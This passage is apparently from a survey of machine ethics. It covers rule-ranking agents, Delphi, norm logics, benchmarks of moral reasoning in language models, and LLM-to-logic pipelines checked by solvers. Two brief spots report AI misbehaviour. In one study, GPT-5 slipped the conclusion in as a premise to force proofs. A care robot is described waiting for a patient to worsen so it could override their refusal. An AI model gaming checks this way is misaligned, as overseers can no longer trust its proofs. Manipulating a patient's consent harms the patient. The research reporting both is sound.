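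The judge taught the agent to rank rescuing people above not pushing them. Over 1,000 test episodes, the agent always delivered the package, and it made a rescue in all 631 episodes in which somebody fell in. It broke the rule against pushing in all 44 episodes where the two obligations conflicted, and in no others. Dargasz notes that people's intuitions about such a conflict vary with the chance that the push will succeed and the harm it would do, but the ranking ignores both. A fixed ranking of promise-keeping and rescue has the same defect. The agent acquires its ranking from a single correction, and if a judge later gave the opposite correction, the update would rank each rule above the other, making the ranking inconsistent.

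Learning the right reasons did not guarantee the behaviour the judge wanted. The agent learned how to carry out its obligations from rewards that Dargasz had written separately. The judge took the rule about the bridge to mean staying off it while anyone was there, but the rewards penalised only pushing, so the agent walked up to people and stopped. The judge kept correcting the agent's reasons even though the mistake was in the rewards.

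In another test, a person permanently blocked one of two bridges. An agent that had learned its delivery route without the safety filter kept trying to enter the blocked bridge and delivered nothing in 1,000 episodes. When Dargasz trained the agent with the filter on, it used the other bridge and delivered every package.

By what standard is such an agent's behaviour moral? Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, take their answer from metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what normative concepts have in common. They distinguish four groups of concepts:

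- **Deontic** concepts, such as right, wrong and permissible, apply to actions and do not come in degrees.
- **Evaluative** concepts, such as good, bad and better than, do come in degrees and allow a neutral middle.
- **Fittingness** concepts, such as justified and appropriate, apply to an agent's response. Someone who donates to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying gets things right, but someone who does it to look good does not.
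- **Reasons** are facts that favour or disfavour an action.

A reward is a number, so it expresses better and worse more naturally than right and wrong, and it doesn't record which fact made an action better. Knoks and Slavkovik mention two known weaknesses of training agents on human feedback. The agents' moral behaviour may not carry over to new environments, and they can justify an action only by saying that they maximised the reward. Dargasz's agent can give a better justification because it can name the rule it acted on. It still needs rewards to learn what a rescue is, and the dispute over the bridge shows that this part of the agent can go wrong independently of the rest.

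### Norms learned from what people say

Most people teach norms by stating them. *A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025) describes how a machine could learn norms from sentences such as "You should not eat in the library". The program turns each sentence into a behaviour, a context and a deontic status, and then has to deal with conflicts between norms.

Suppose Karli said weeks ago, "Do not help me cook", and now says, "Help me cook these vegetables". Olson's logic lets the newer and more specific norm override the older one where the two overlap, so the program infers that it should help with the vegetables but not with the rest of the cooking. Lawyers have long used the preferences for newer and for more specific norms as rules of thumb, whereas Olson derives them from the semantics of standard deontic logic after making its inferences defeasible.

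To learn what a group believes, the program combines statements from many people using Dempster–Shafer theory, in which a statement can support a set of possibilities without favouring any one of them. If Karli says, "You don't have to wear shoes in public", she may think that shoes are optional or that they are forbidden. The program assigns 0.9 to these two possibilities together. If the other 0.1 stays uncommitted, the program's degree of belief that shoes are not required is 0.9, and the highest degree the evidence allows is 1. The average is 0.95, above Olson's threshold of 0.9, so the program accepts the conclusion. For "shoes are optional", the two figures are 0 and 1, which average 0.5, so the program does not accept it.

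A group's beliefs may be wrong, so Olson adds seven moral axioms that override anything the program learns. Six forbid harm, lying, unfairness, breaking agreements, restricting people's freedom and keeping them from necessary resources. The seventh requires helping others. He also designed a test called the Inverted World, based on questionnaires that psychologists use to study whether children distinguish morality from convention. In each of its 109 cases, 34 moral and 75 conventional, the program receives the opposite of the usual norm, such as "You should hit people". The program should accept the inverted conventions, such as eating with one's fingers, and reject the inverted moral norms.

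The axioms work only when the program can infer that they apply. Hitting is easy to classify as harm, but Olson had to add 120 facts and 20 rules to the program's background knowledge, including one that classifies banishing someone for a disability as discrimination. If such a rule is missing, the program accepts what it is told. The test also slightly favours his approach, because where earlier studies disagreed about whether a case was moral or conventional, he chose the label that fitted the axioms.

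The axioms are also strict. A prohibition covers every more specific act of the same kind, so the program would forbid even a lie that saves somebody from a murderer. Olson's theory allows axioms with conditions, but the designer would have to add an exception for lying to murderers, as Icard and colleagues did when they encoded Constant's view.

### Delphi

Delphi returns a short judgement, such as "it's rude", when a user types in a situation, such as "ignoring a phone call from my friend". It has no list of features or rules. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and several universities released it in October 2021 and described it in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account.

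Researchers trained Delphi, a language model with 11 billion parameters, on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a set of 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations compiled from four existing datasets. Most of the judgements came from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States.

On Norm Bank situations it had not seen in training, Delphi's answers matched people's judgements 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4 without examples and 60.2% for GPT-3. Delphi's answers also changed with context. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. No one had written rules for these cases, whereas GenEth could not have processed the sentences until an ethicist had scored them.

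Delphi's failures became public within days. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors to the website easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers, and the institute then added a disclaimer and later terms that users had to accept. Delphi also had trouble judging illegal acts. The researchers' example, reported in Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, was that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light.

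Jiang and colleagues later tested Delphi for bias with 8,094 statements, each assigning one of 38 human rights to one of 213 groups, as in "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of all the statements and about 6% of those concerning groups defined by wealth or class. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", the overall figure fell to 0.2%, so some of the errors may have come from describing the world as it is rather than as it ought to be. Delphi's answers about other cultures were also patchy. It labelled eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there find it offensive.

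A more fundamental criticism is that Delphi averages opinions and presents the result as a moral verdict. Jiang and colleagues reply that it only predicts people's judgements, which they don't endorse. They cite the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for moral principles in patterns among many people's judgements about cases. But Rawls later argued that a theory must also be able to correct those judgements, and Delphi has no theory. Delphi also hides disagreement. If 60% of annotators approve of an act and 40% object, a program that learns to predict the most likely label will answer "it's okay", just as it would if everyone approved.

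To supply the missing half, Jiang and colleagues built a hybrid version that uses a *moral constraint graph*:

1. The program rephrases the situation in several ways and splits it into parts. "Mass genocide for greater good" yields "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good", among others.
2. Delphi judges each phrase as positive, neutral or negative.
3. Hand-written rules, based on ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill", add further judgements.
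4. Every judgement becomes a node, and an edge joins two nodes if they are logically inconsistent.
5. A solver looks for the verdict that satisfies as many of the logical constraints as possible.

On its own, Delphi classed the genocide example as neutral. Nearly every other node in the graph was negative, and the final verdict was negative too. The hybrid improved accuracy by 3.7% on a set of extreme questions that Delphi had misjudged, but lowered it by 2.0% on ordinary Norm Bank cases.

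A reader can now see which judgements went into a verdict and which the solver discarded. But the edges record only that two judgements clash, not that one fact outweighs or cancels another, so the graph contains much less moral information than a normative graph. The solver also cannot detect an error that Delphi makes in every rephrasing unless one of the ten principles covers it.

### Values and norms in language models

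Jiang and colleagues saw GPT-4's 79.5% as a sign that language models need explicit moral teaching. But Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only 0.1% of the examples, which suggests that a small amount of teaching has a large effect. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) used no human labels. Its method starts with a few random labels and changes them step by step, keeping a change if the model can then predict the labels better from one another and the labels don't contradict each other. On a sample of 2,024 Norm Bank items, the resulting labels were at least 81% accurate for each of four open models, so the models evidently already contained much of the moral knowledge in the Norm Bank.

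The method did well on everyday morality and worse on utilitarian comparisons. One 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 65% to 86% on everyday morality, but only from 52% to 60% on the comparisons. The method erred on 4.1% of the human rights statements on average, less than half the rate of ordinary chat models but more than Delphi's 1.3%. It can find a model's most consistent view, but that view may not be a good one, because a set of prejudices can also be coherent.

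All these scores measure agreement with people. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is only half of what an evaluation should cover. They distinguish two problems:

- **The value problem:** given a moral question q and a population π, predict P(j | q, π), the distribution of judgements j that the population would give.
- **The norm problem:** given q and a moral theory T, produce a judgement j and a justification r that validly derives j from T's principles and the morally relevant features of q.

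A model can predict people's moral judgements without being able to derive a verdict from an ethical theory, or the reverse. In Ross's promise case, it might correctly predict that 95% of people would help the stranger but be unable to derive this from Ross's duties. It might also correctly derive that Kant, as Ross reads him, would keep the appointment, although hardly anyone agrees with that choice.

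Kierans and colleagues examined nine benchmarks and found none that met all their criteria for testing norms. Some test less than their descriptions claim. One defines moral reasoning as applying principles to reach justified conclusions, but scores models using Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of what people care about, such as care, fairness and loyalty. People who care about harm can still disagree about what to do, because a utilitarian adds up the harms, while a Kantian refuses to use anyone merely as a means, whatever the total.

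Some researchers want experts to write down what each moral theory prescribes in a shared formal vocabulary, as an answer key. This would help, but earlier encodings suggest that people would dispute the key. Two programmers who both accept the principle of double effect can get opposite verdicts on the footbridge dilemma if only one of them uses separate variables for the man's body and his death.

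MoReBench (Chiu et al., 2025) is the most detailed current test of moral reasoning. For each dilemma, philosophers wrote 10 to 30 criteria for what a good analysis should consider, and another model checks whether an answer meets them. Leading models met about 60% to 75% of the criteria. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think the test underrates the models because they wrote essays while the philosophers made lists. They asked seven models to write lists of criteria for 100 of the dilemmas and measured how much of the philosophers' lists the models' lists covered.

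| Model | Philosophers' points covered by the model's list | Score for the model's essay |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

Zhu and Lazar compared 11 models with the philosophers on 100 dilemmas and counted 5,748 considerations that only a model had raised and 2,542 that only the philosophers had. They also found that 44% of the human criteria were too specific by MoReBench's own standard. Rewriting those criteria raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

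This is good evidence that models can identify what matters in a case, but weaker evidence that they can weigh those considerations. A tiny model's list covered more than Gemini's, although its essay scored 18 points lower, so the list test barely separates strong models from weak ones. Zhu and Lazar accept that writing a list shows what a model knows, and that organising the points into a sound argument is a different skill. They also cite less favourable results, including a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in clear cases.

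### Moral distinctions inside a model

Researchers can also look for moral distinctions in a model's internal states instead of its answers. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained six *linear probes* on small open models, each to separate sentences about one moral concern from neutral sentences. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as input, and it defines a direction in the space of those numbers. If all six directions were the same, the model would represent only that a text is about morality, whereas perpendicular directions would mean it represents the concerns as unrelated.

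The result lay in between, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones), compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas in which two concerns conflict, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. Part of the direction for a dilemma lay in the plane of its two concerns, 2.7 times as much as for mismatched pairs, but most of it lay outside that plane.

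These models therefore have some moral structure that nobody designed, though it falls far short of a graph of reasons. Each of the six probes learned from only 32 pairs of sentences, and the shared part may reflect emotional tone rather than morality. Finding information with a probe also doesn't show that the model uses it to reach a verdict.

### Principles in ordinary language

The companies that build the leading models also write documents describing how they want the models to behave. This is a top-down method because the designers choose the content, but the documents have no formal semantics. A formal semantics fixes the meaning of each formula, so any correct prover will derive the same consequences from the same formulas. The conclusions drawn from a document in ordinary English depend on its interpreter, which here is a trained model.

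One such document is OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company intends its models to behave and whose instructions they should prioritize when instructions conflict. Anthropic calls the document for its model Claude a constitution.

Suppose a grieving user asks whether their mother suffered before she died, and the records show that she did. Honesty and care may favour different answers. Drechsler and Plump's program would look up the two priorities and report which came first. If a document instead states both requirements in ordinary English, no prover can derive the answer from it. The only way to find out how a model will respond is to give it the question, and a small change in wording might change the result. But the model can take account of how the user asked and what they seem to want to know, which no one has managed to put into a table of priorities.

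Only tests of a model's behaviour can show whether it follows its document outside the situations it trained on. Knoks and Slavkovik question whether moral behaviour learned from human feedback carries over to new environments, and the same doubt applies to behaviour learned from a document.

### Formal and learned systems compared

Learned systems cover far more situations than formal ones. A language model accepts any situation that a user can describe. GenEth's principle for cars cannot be used in a hospital, and even on the road somebody has to score each new case. Kierans and colleagues point out that no general method exists for identifying the morally relevant features of a situation. Every formal system in this field leaves that task to people, and Zhu and Lazar found that it is the part language models do best.

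Formal systems are easier to check for consistency. GenEth's principle cannot contradict its training cases, and when it ranks each of two actions above the other, as in the swerve case, anyone can find the two clauses responsible. Delphi gave no such guarantee. Carnegie Council reports that Delphi called spending $15,000 or $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children okay, but $15 billion wasteful. Delphi has no rule that people could inspect to see why the limit falls between the last two amounts.

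As *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes, GenEth can explain a decision by reporting how two options compared on each feature and citing the principle that decided between them. Users can trace each clause of the principle back to the cases that produced it. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018) applies this to an agent that chooses every action by such a principle. A language model's justifications are much more readable, but they may not describe the process that produced the verdict. They may therefore fail James Moor's test for the same reason as a defence composed afterwards.

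The systems differ most in how much work they take to correct. One new case repairs GenEth's principle. One objection from the judge changes the ranking in Dargasz's agent, although that change then applies everywhere, including where it shouldn't. To reduce Delphi's bias, Jiang and colleagues selected 78,131 questions from users of the website, had at least three people check each answer, and retrained the model. Its error rate on the human rights statements fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. The hybrid version takes less work to correct, since a designer can edit one of its hand-written rules and see which nodes in the graph change.

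## Language models that translate cases into logic

Before a formal system can judge a case, somebody has to write down the facts, and language models are good at picking out facts from ordinary prose. Several research groups therefore use a language model to translate the case into formulas, a step called *autoformalization*, and a solver or theorem prover to work out what follows from them. Solvers are reliable and explainable but need input in a precise logical format, according to the survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026).

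### From a story to a proof

Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, describe a pipeline with four stages. It could handle Ross's promise case like this:

1. **Translation.** The language model reads the facts, a proposed verdict and an explanation of the verdict, and writes each as a formula. It might write "the stranger is hurt", "if the stranger is injured, the agent ought to help" and, as the verdict, "the agent ought to help".
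2. **Checking.** The software checks that the formulas are well formed and that the premises do not contradict one another. Contradictory premises would prove any verdict.
3. **Proof.** A theorem prover tries to derive the verdict. Here it fails, because "hurt" and "injured" are different symbols and no formula connects them.
4. **Repair.** The language model receives the step that failed and revises the explanation, for example by adding "if the stranger is hurt, the stranger is injured". The pipeline then runs again.

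Other pipelines use a satisfiability solver, usually Z3, which checks whether a set of logical constraints can all be true together. To test whether a verdict follows from the premises, the pipeline adds the verdict's negation to them. If these formulas cannot all be true, the verdict follows. If the premises cannot be true together with the verdict itself, they rule it out. Otherwise, the premises do not determine whether the verdict is true.

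### Which errors a solver can catch

A proof can be valid even if the translation is wrong. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) call a translation faithful if its formulas preserve the meaning of the original text, and they classify the ways a translation can be unfaithful. The table applies their main types of error to the promise case.

| Error | Example | Can a solver catch it? |
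|---|---|---|
| Contradictory premises | "There is time for both" and "there is not time for both" | Yes |
| Missing premise | No formula says that the stranger is injured | Yes, if the proof needs it |
| Reversed conditional | "If the agent ought to help, the stranger is injured" | Only if the proof then fails |
| Dropped condition | "Keep every promise" instead of "keep a promise unless the friend releases you" | Usually not |
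| Invented premise | "Promises to friends never bind" | No, unless it causes a contradiction |
| Verdict added as a premise | "The agent ought to help" | No, unless it causes a contradiction |

A solver generally exposes errors that block a proof but misses errors that make a proof easier. Even a contradiction does not show where the mistake is, because it may be in the original text. In seven problems from a standard dataset, Kim and colleagues found that the original English premises contradicted each other.

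Researchers gave 303 logic problems to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, both since superseded. When a model wrote the translation and the proof together, it usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof. The results were worse when the researchers set the translation first and then asked for a proof. GPT-5 added premises in 107 of 909 attempts, and in more than half of these the new premise was the conclusion itself. A program can detect such additions by comparing the two versions.

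DeepSeek-R1 almost never added premises, but it sometimes mistranslated them at the start. Comparing versions cannot reveal these errors. In one problem, it translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and a language model checking the translations missed the change.

### Dilemmas from novels

At Google DeepMind, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, used a solver to select moral dilemmas for training a language model. Another model, Gemma-4 31B, extracted 185 candidates from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. For each candidate it wrote formulas for the situation, P, and for two duties, D₁ and D₂. Z3 then checked three things:

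- P and D₁ can be true together.
- P and D₂ can be true together.
- P, D₁ and D₂ cannot all be true together.

An encoding that passes describes a situation in which the agent can fulfil either duty but not both. Of the 185 candidates, 156 passed.

The check can catch an omission. Suppose the model encodes Ross's case with the duties "keep the appointment" and "help" but omits the fact that there is no time for both. The solver finds that the agent can do both and rejects the encoding.

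However, the researchers had told the model to make the duties mutually exclusive where possible, and suggested writing one as X and the other as "not X". A model that follows this suggestion can write "help" and "do not help", which passes without mentioning time. An encoding of a trivial choice would also pass, such as one that gives a thirsty guest a duty to drink tea and a duty not to.

Even the example in their instructions fails the check. In it, a man steals a loaf to feed his sister's starving child. The formulas for the situation (P) state that the child is starving, that the man has no legal way to get food and that he has stolen the bread. The duty to obey the law (D₂) is "the bread is not stolen", which contradicts the last fact, so P and D₂ cannot both be true. Deleting that fact fixes the encoding. System E had the same problem, because its user had to decide which facts were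 settled and which were still up to the agent.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues acknowledge that Z3 checks the formulas, not the story, and they report no human check of the translations. The 156 passes therefore show that the model can write pairs of incompatible formulas, but they are weak evidence that it found 156 dilemmas or represented them faithfully. The formulas also treat every duty as absolute, so they cannot express that preventing serious harm outweighs keeping a promise.

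### Consistency and validity

The researchers then trained a smaller Gemma model on these dilemmas. For each one, the model wrote eight answers from the standpoint of an assigned theory, such as utilitarianism or care ethics. It compared the answers in pairs and received a higher reward for those it judged better argued. The reward did not depend on the solver.

| Test | Before training | After training |
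|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options appear in reverse order (ambiguous cases) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable from five choices | 56.5% | 53.4% |
| Sides with whoever is telling the story, whichever side that is | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |

A model is *consistent* if its verdict stays the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the order of the options. *Validity* here means that the verdict is sound, which the researchers measure by whether it matches a reference answer and holds up when a user gives a slanted account. In logic, by contrast, an argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises. A judge who convicts every defendant is perfectly consistent, so consistency alone is weak evidence of validity.

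Training made the model more decisive. It used "must" and "should" more often and gave fewer reasons introduced by "because". The fall in accuracy on fables is small, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 4.8 percentage points, and the researchers trained each version of the model only once, but the results give no sign that its moral judgement improved. Four well-chosen examples in the prompt made the model more consistent without any training, cutting the order effect to 2.1%.

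Every training run used dilemmas that had passed the solver's filter, so the study does not show whether the filter helped. A version trained on invented dilemmas became about as consistent as the one trained on literary dilemmas.

### A solver for Reddit disputes

*Are You the A-hole?* (Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues, 2026) used a solver to combine many people's judgements of the same case. The data came from a Reddit forum where users describe a personal conflict and commenters say whether the poster, both sides or nobody is to blame. The forum adopts the label of the highest-scoring comment. Munir and colleagues call this the majority verdict, although most commenters may not have chosen it.

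They selected 600 posts on which commenters were sharply divided. From each comment, GPT-5.1 extracted four yes-or-no claims: whether the poster caused harm, intended it, showed empathy and apologised. It also rated the comment's reasoning from 1 to 5 on five scales, which determine how much each claim weighs:

- **Harm and intent:** (justification + deliberation) × freedom from bias
- **Empathy and apology:** (ethical principle + fairness) × freedom from bias

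Each claim becomes a *soft constraint*, which Z3 may violate at a cost equal to the claim's weight. The solver looks for the answers with the lowest total cost. Suppose one comment says that the poster caused harm and has ratings of 5, 4 and 4, so its claim weighs (5 + 4) × 4 = 36. Three other comments deny the harm, each with a weight of (2 + 1) × 3 = 9. Denying the harm costs 36 and accepting it costs 27, so the solver accepts it. A fixed table then gives the verdict:

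| Harm? | Intended? | Empathy or apology? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Either | The poster is not to blame |
| Yes | Yes | Either | The poster is to blame |
| Yes | No | Yes | Nobody is to blame |
| Yes | No | No | Both sides are to blame |

No constraint connects the four claims, so the solver in effect settles each one separately by weighted vote, and a spreadsheet would give the same results. The only logic that links the claims is in the table Munir and colleagues wrote, though they credit the solver with enforcing logical coherence.

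The system changed the forum's verdict on 372 of the 600 posts, most often from "not to blame" to "to blame". In one case the poster had called a man a creep and slammed a door on him. The most popular reaction excused the poster because a sister had been intrusive, while some better-argued comments pointed out that the man was autistic.

Munir and colleagues think such comments explain the stricter verdicts. But the table may also explain them, since it assigns blame to the poster for any intentional harm, however well justified. The rescuer in Welsh's burning house deliberately breaks a door and would be to blame, unless GPT-5.1 had already classified the justified damage as not harm. The researchers could test this by applying the same quality weights to the commenters' own labels, without using the table. If the verdicts were equally strict, the table would not be the cause.

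Of the four studies discussed here, this one has the best evidence that its translations are faithful. Reviewers checked GPT-5.1's output for 400 comments and found that 81% matched the text. Another 10% had too little justification, and 7% misattributed something to the poster.

Human reviewers also agreed with the final verdict on 86% of 50 posts. They did not know the forum's verdict or the solver's answers to the four questions, but Munir and colleagues do not say whether the reviewers could see the solver's verdict, which might have influenced them. Only one person reviewed each post, so it is unclear how often two reviewers would have agreed.

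### Which logic to translate into

Farjami and colleagues tested whether the choice of logic affects the pipeline. They wrote 103 examples of reasoning, 47 of them about bioethics, and had GPT-4o or a DeepSeek model translate each into four logics. LogiKEy let them use the same prover for all four. An attempt succeeded if the prover derived the verdict after at most three repairs.

| Logic | Success with GPT-4o | Success with DeepSeek |
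|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | 39.8% | 42.7% |
| Standard deontic logic | 77.7% | 76.7% |
| System E | 51.5% | 60.2% |
| Carmo and Jones's logic | 74.8% | 61.2% |

First-order logic did best on common-sense reasoning and worse on ethics. It has no built-in rule that whatever is obligatory is permitted, so the language model has to add one.

In one example, a patient confused by a high fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. A refusal is normally a reason not to treat, out of respect for the patient's autonomy. The fever undercuts this reason, because the patient is not making a competent choice. The benefit of treatment remains, so the verdict is that the doctor ought to treat.

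None of the four logics has an operator for "is a reason for". In first-order logic, the model made this phrase a predicate. In standard deontic logic, it turned the whole statement "the refusal is a reason not to treat" into a single symbol, so nothing connected that reason to what the doctor ought to do. Only the attempt in Carmo and Jones's logic succeeded. In it, the model wrote each reason as a conditional obligation and added a premise that the obligation to provide life-saving treatment "takes precedence" when a refusal is not autonomous.

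That premise contains the moral judgement at issue. Somebody who thinks that even a confused patient may refuse treatment would reject it, but the prover would still accept it. The success rates therefore show how easily the language model can complete a proof in each logic, not how well the formulas capture the original reasoning. The pipeline checks only syntax and consistency. Farjami and colleagues do not report having human readers compare the formulas with the text, and they say they did not evaluate whether people would find the repairs natural.

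### Counting contradictions

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, looked for contradictions among a model's own answers. They wrote four scenarios and asked about each from the standpoints of duty, utility and virtue, wording each question three ways. Three small open models answered every question. Gemini agents and human annotators translated the answers into modal logic, and the researchers compared each model's answers to the three wordings of a question in pairs.

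They report contradiction rates of up to 78%. This figure comes from the duty-based questions about one scenario, in which somebody tells their mother, who has dementia, that her dead husband is at the shops. Seven of the nine pairs of answers to those questions conflicted. Across all scenarios and standpoints, 19 of the 108 pairs in their results conflicted, or about 18%.

Some of these conflicts depend on the translation. In the dementia scenario, one answer was that the rightness of the lie depends on motives and consequences, and another was that it depends on weighing honesty against protecting the mother. The formulas express "depends on" as "if and only if", which is much stronger, but they can still all be true together. Nokhiz and colleagues count the pair as a conflict because the statements "do not completely align".

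In a scenario about library funding, a model's answer was that sending money to small rural branches is "morally justifiable". The formula expresses this as an obligation, which conflicts with another answer that favouring busy branches might also be justifiable. The two answers would have been compatible if the formula had expressed permission.

Nokhiz and colleagues do not report how accurate the translations were. The questions also differed more than the method allows. One question about dismissing an employee described leniency as merciful, and another described dismissal as a sign of integrity. A model that agreed with both would be too ready to accept a user's framing, a fault that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues measured without formulas.

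### Finding norms by situation and behaviour

A translator also needs the norms that apply to a case. Han, Yeom and Kim (2026), in *IREA*, find them using a much simpler structure than a logical formula. A language model reduces every story and norm to a situation and a behaviour. For example, a long story about somebody who stops contacting a rude friend becomes the situation "a friend repeatedly treats you disrespectfully" and the behaviour "avoiding the friend". The program turns these descriptions into vectors, retrieves the norms whose vectors are closest to the story's, and gives them to a language model, which makes the judgement without a solver.

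With one standard method of producing the vectors, the program ranked the right norm in its top ten for 65.5% of everyday dilemmas, up from 49.1% when it matched the original texts. For cases about customs in different cultures, the figure rose from 71.0% to 91.1%. Giving GPT-4o-mini a single retrieved norm raised its accuracy from 80.1% to 95.3% on the cultural cases, but only from 70.7% to 71.8% on the everyday dilemmas.

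Even that small gain depended on Claude Haiku 4.5 writing a matching norm for each story. When Han and colleagues instead retrieved norms from a separate collection of 2,000, using one norm lowered accuracy on the everyday dilemmas to 66.4%, and using ten raised it to 72.0%.

Translation errors can lead this program to the wrong norm too. In one case, a man ended a relationship after his girlfriend had distrusted him for years. The translation focused on his asking to see a photo on her phone, so the program retrieved a norm about people who take intimate photos of an ex. Han and colleagues also note that their two-part structure may not capture conflicts or priorities among norms. In Ross's case, the program might retrieve both the norm about promises and the norm about rescue without indicating which takes priority.

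### What people still have to do

Contracts are a good test of translation because they are already meant to be precise. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) asked five language models whether statements followed from real confidentiality agreements. They labelled the answers by a strict logical standard, which should favour a solver. But translating the text into logic and running the Z3 solver was more accurate than asking the model directly for only one of the five, Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose accuracy rose from 63.1% to 74.5%. For three of the others, accuracy with the solver was between 42% and 48%, no better than always giving the most common answer.

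The main difficulty was unstated assumptions. One agreement covers all information disclosed, in whatever form. Most readers would conclude that this can include spoken information, but Z3 can't derive that unless a formula includes speech as one of the forms. Two human annotators disagreed on 19% of the labels, mostly about whether the text supported a statement without a further assumption. Moral cases probably omit even more, as the missing fact about time in Ross's case suggests.

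Language models save people much of the work of writing formulas. Researchers are also trying this on legislation, for example in *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025). But someone still has to check the result. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) argues that no automated system can verify a translation with high certainty. In one common method, a second model translates the formulas back into ordinary language and a third compares that translation with the original, but then someone has to establish how accurate those models are.

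People still choose what the formulas can express, too. Munir and colleagues decided that blame depends on harm, intent, empathy and apology, and wrote the table that turns these factors into verdicts. GPT-5.1 assessed these factors in each case but could not add others. The researchers acknowledge that their list leaves out consent and differences in power.

People therefore have to choose a vocabulary and check translations instead of writing the formulas themselves. How much work this saves depends on the use. When a forum post has at least 50 comments, a few random misreadings will rarely change the outcome, though a confusing post could make the model misread every comment in the same way. The confused patient's case has only one translation, so somebody has to read each formula and each added premise before relying on the proof. That is probably still quicker than writing them all,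 and a doctor who disagrees with the verdict can see which premise to reject.

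## What these structures can express and compute

Even a perfect translation of a case is useless if the formalism cannot express the relevant moral rule, or if the program cannot reach a verdict in a practical amount of time. These are separate problems. Standard deontic logic cannot express how far one duty outweighs another, however fast the computer is. A utilitarian sum over all possible plans is easy to write down but may take too long to evaluate.

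### Treating two patients alike

One exact result about expressiveness comes from reinforcement learning. An agent moves between states by taking actions, and a reward function assigns a number to each step. A *policy* specifies which action to take in each state. Its *value* is the total reward it earns from the start, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every step of delay. A reward is *Markov* if it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. According to the "reward hypothesis", maximising such a total can express everything we mean by goals and purposes.

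Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that no Markov reward can express certain tasks. One task requires a robot on a grid to always move in the same direction, whichever it is. Another requires an agent with two actions to choose a different one in each of two states. Swapping the names of the actions in one state turns this into a requirement to choose the same action in both, which is the moral rule "treat both alike".

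Suppose a doctor sees patient A and then patient B, who have the same illness. Treatments 1 and 2 are equally good, and the rule requires only that both patients get the same one. The two states are "A is waiting" and "B is waiting". Let a₁ and a₂ be the rewards for giving treatments 1 and 2 to A, and b₁ and b₂ the rewards for giving them to B.

| Policy | Treats both alike? | Value |
|---|---|---|
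| Treatment 1 for both | Yes | a₁ + γb₁ |
| Treatment 2 for both | Yes | a₂ + γb₂ |
| Treatment 1 for A, 2 for B | No | a₁ + γb₂ |
| Treatment 2 for A, 1 for B | No | a₂ + γb₁ |

The values of the two equal policies add up to a₁ + a₂ + γb₁ + γb₂, and so do the values of the two unequal ones. If both equal policies ranked above both unequal ones, the equal policies would have the larger sum, so no choice of rewards can produce that ranking.

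This calculation assumes that A's treatment does not affect whether the doctor goes on to see B. Abel and colleagues proved that the task is inexpressible even without this assumption, for any discount factor and any way the agent moves between the two states.

The difficulty is that the state "B is waiting" does not record what A received. A designer can replace it with two states, "B is waiting and A got treatment 1" and "B is waiting and A got treatment 2", and set the reward to 1 for giving B the same treatment as A and 0 for everything else. Every policy that treats the patients alike then has a value of γ, and every other policy has a value of 0. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that a simple construction of this kind resolves one of the counterexamples from Abel and colleagues.

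Deontic logic can express the rule in a single formula, O((A1 ∧ B1) ∨ (A2 ∧ B2)), where A1 means that A gets treatment 1. A normative graph can also express it if the options are the four complete plans, since the designer can then attach a reason to each plan as a whole. Numerical scores can express the rule exactly if plans that give A and B the same treatment score 1 and the others score 0, but no scores for the separate steps add up to these plan scores.

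Many other moral rules connect acts at different times. Missing an appointment is wrong only if one has agreed to it. The care robot that waited for a patient to deteriorate, so that it could override their refusal, did nothing forbidden when it gave the medicine. A reward based only on the patient's present condition could not penalise the waiting.

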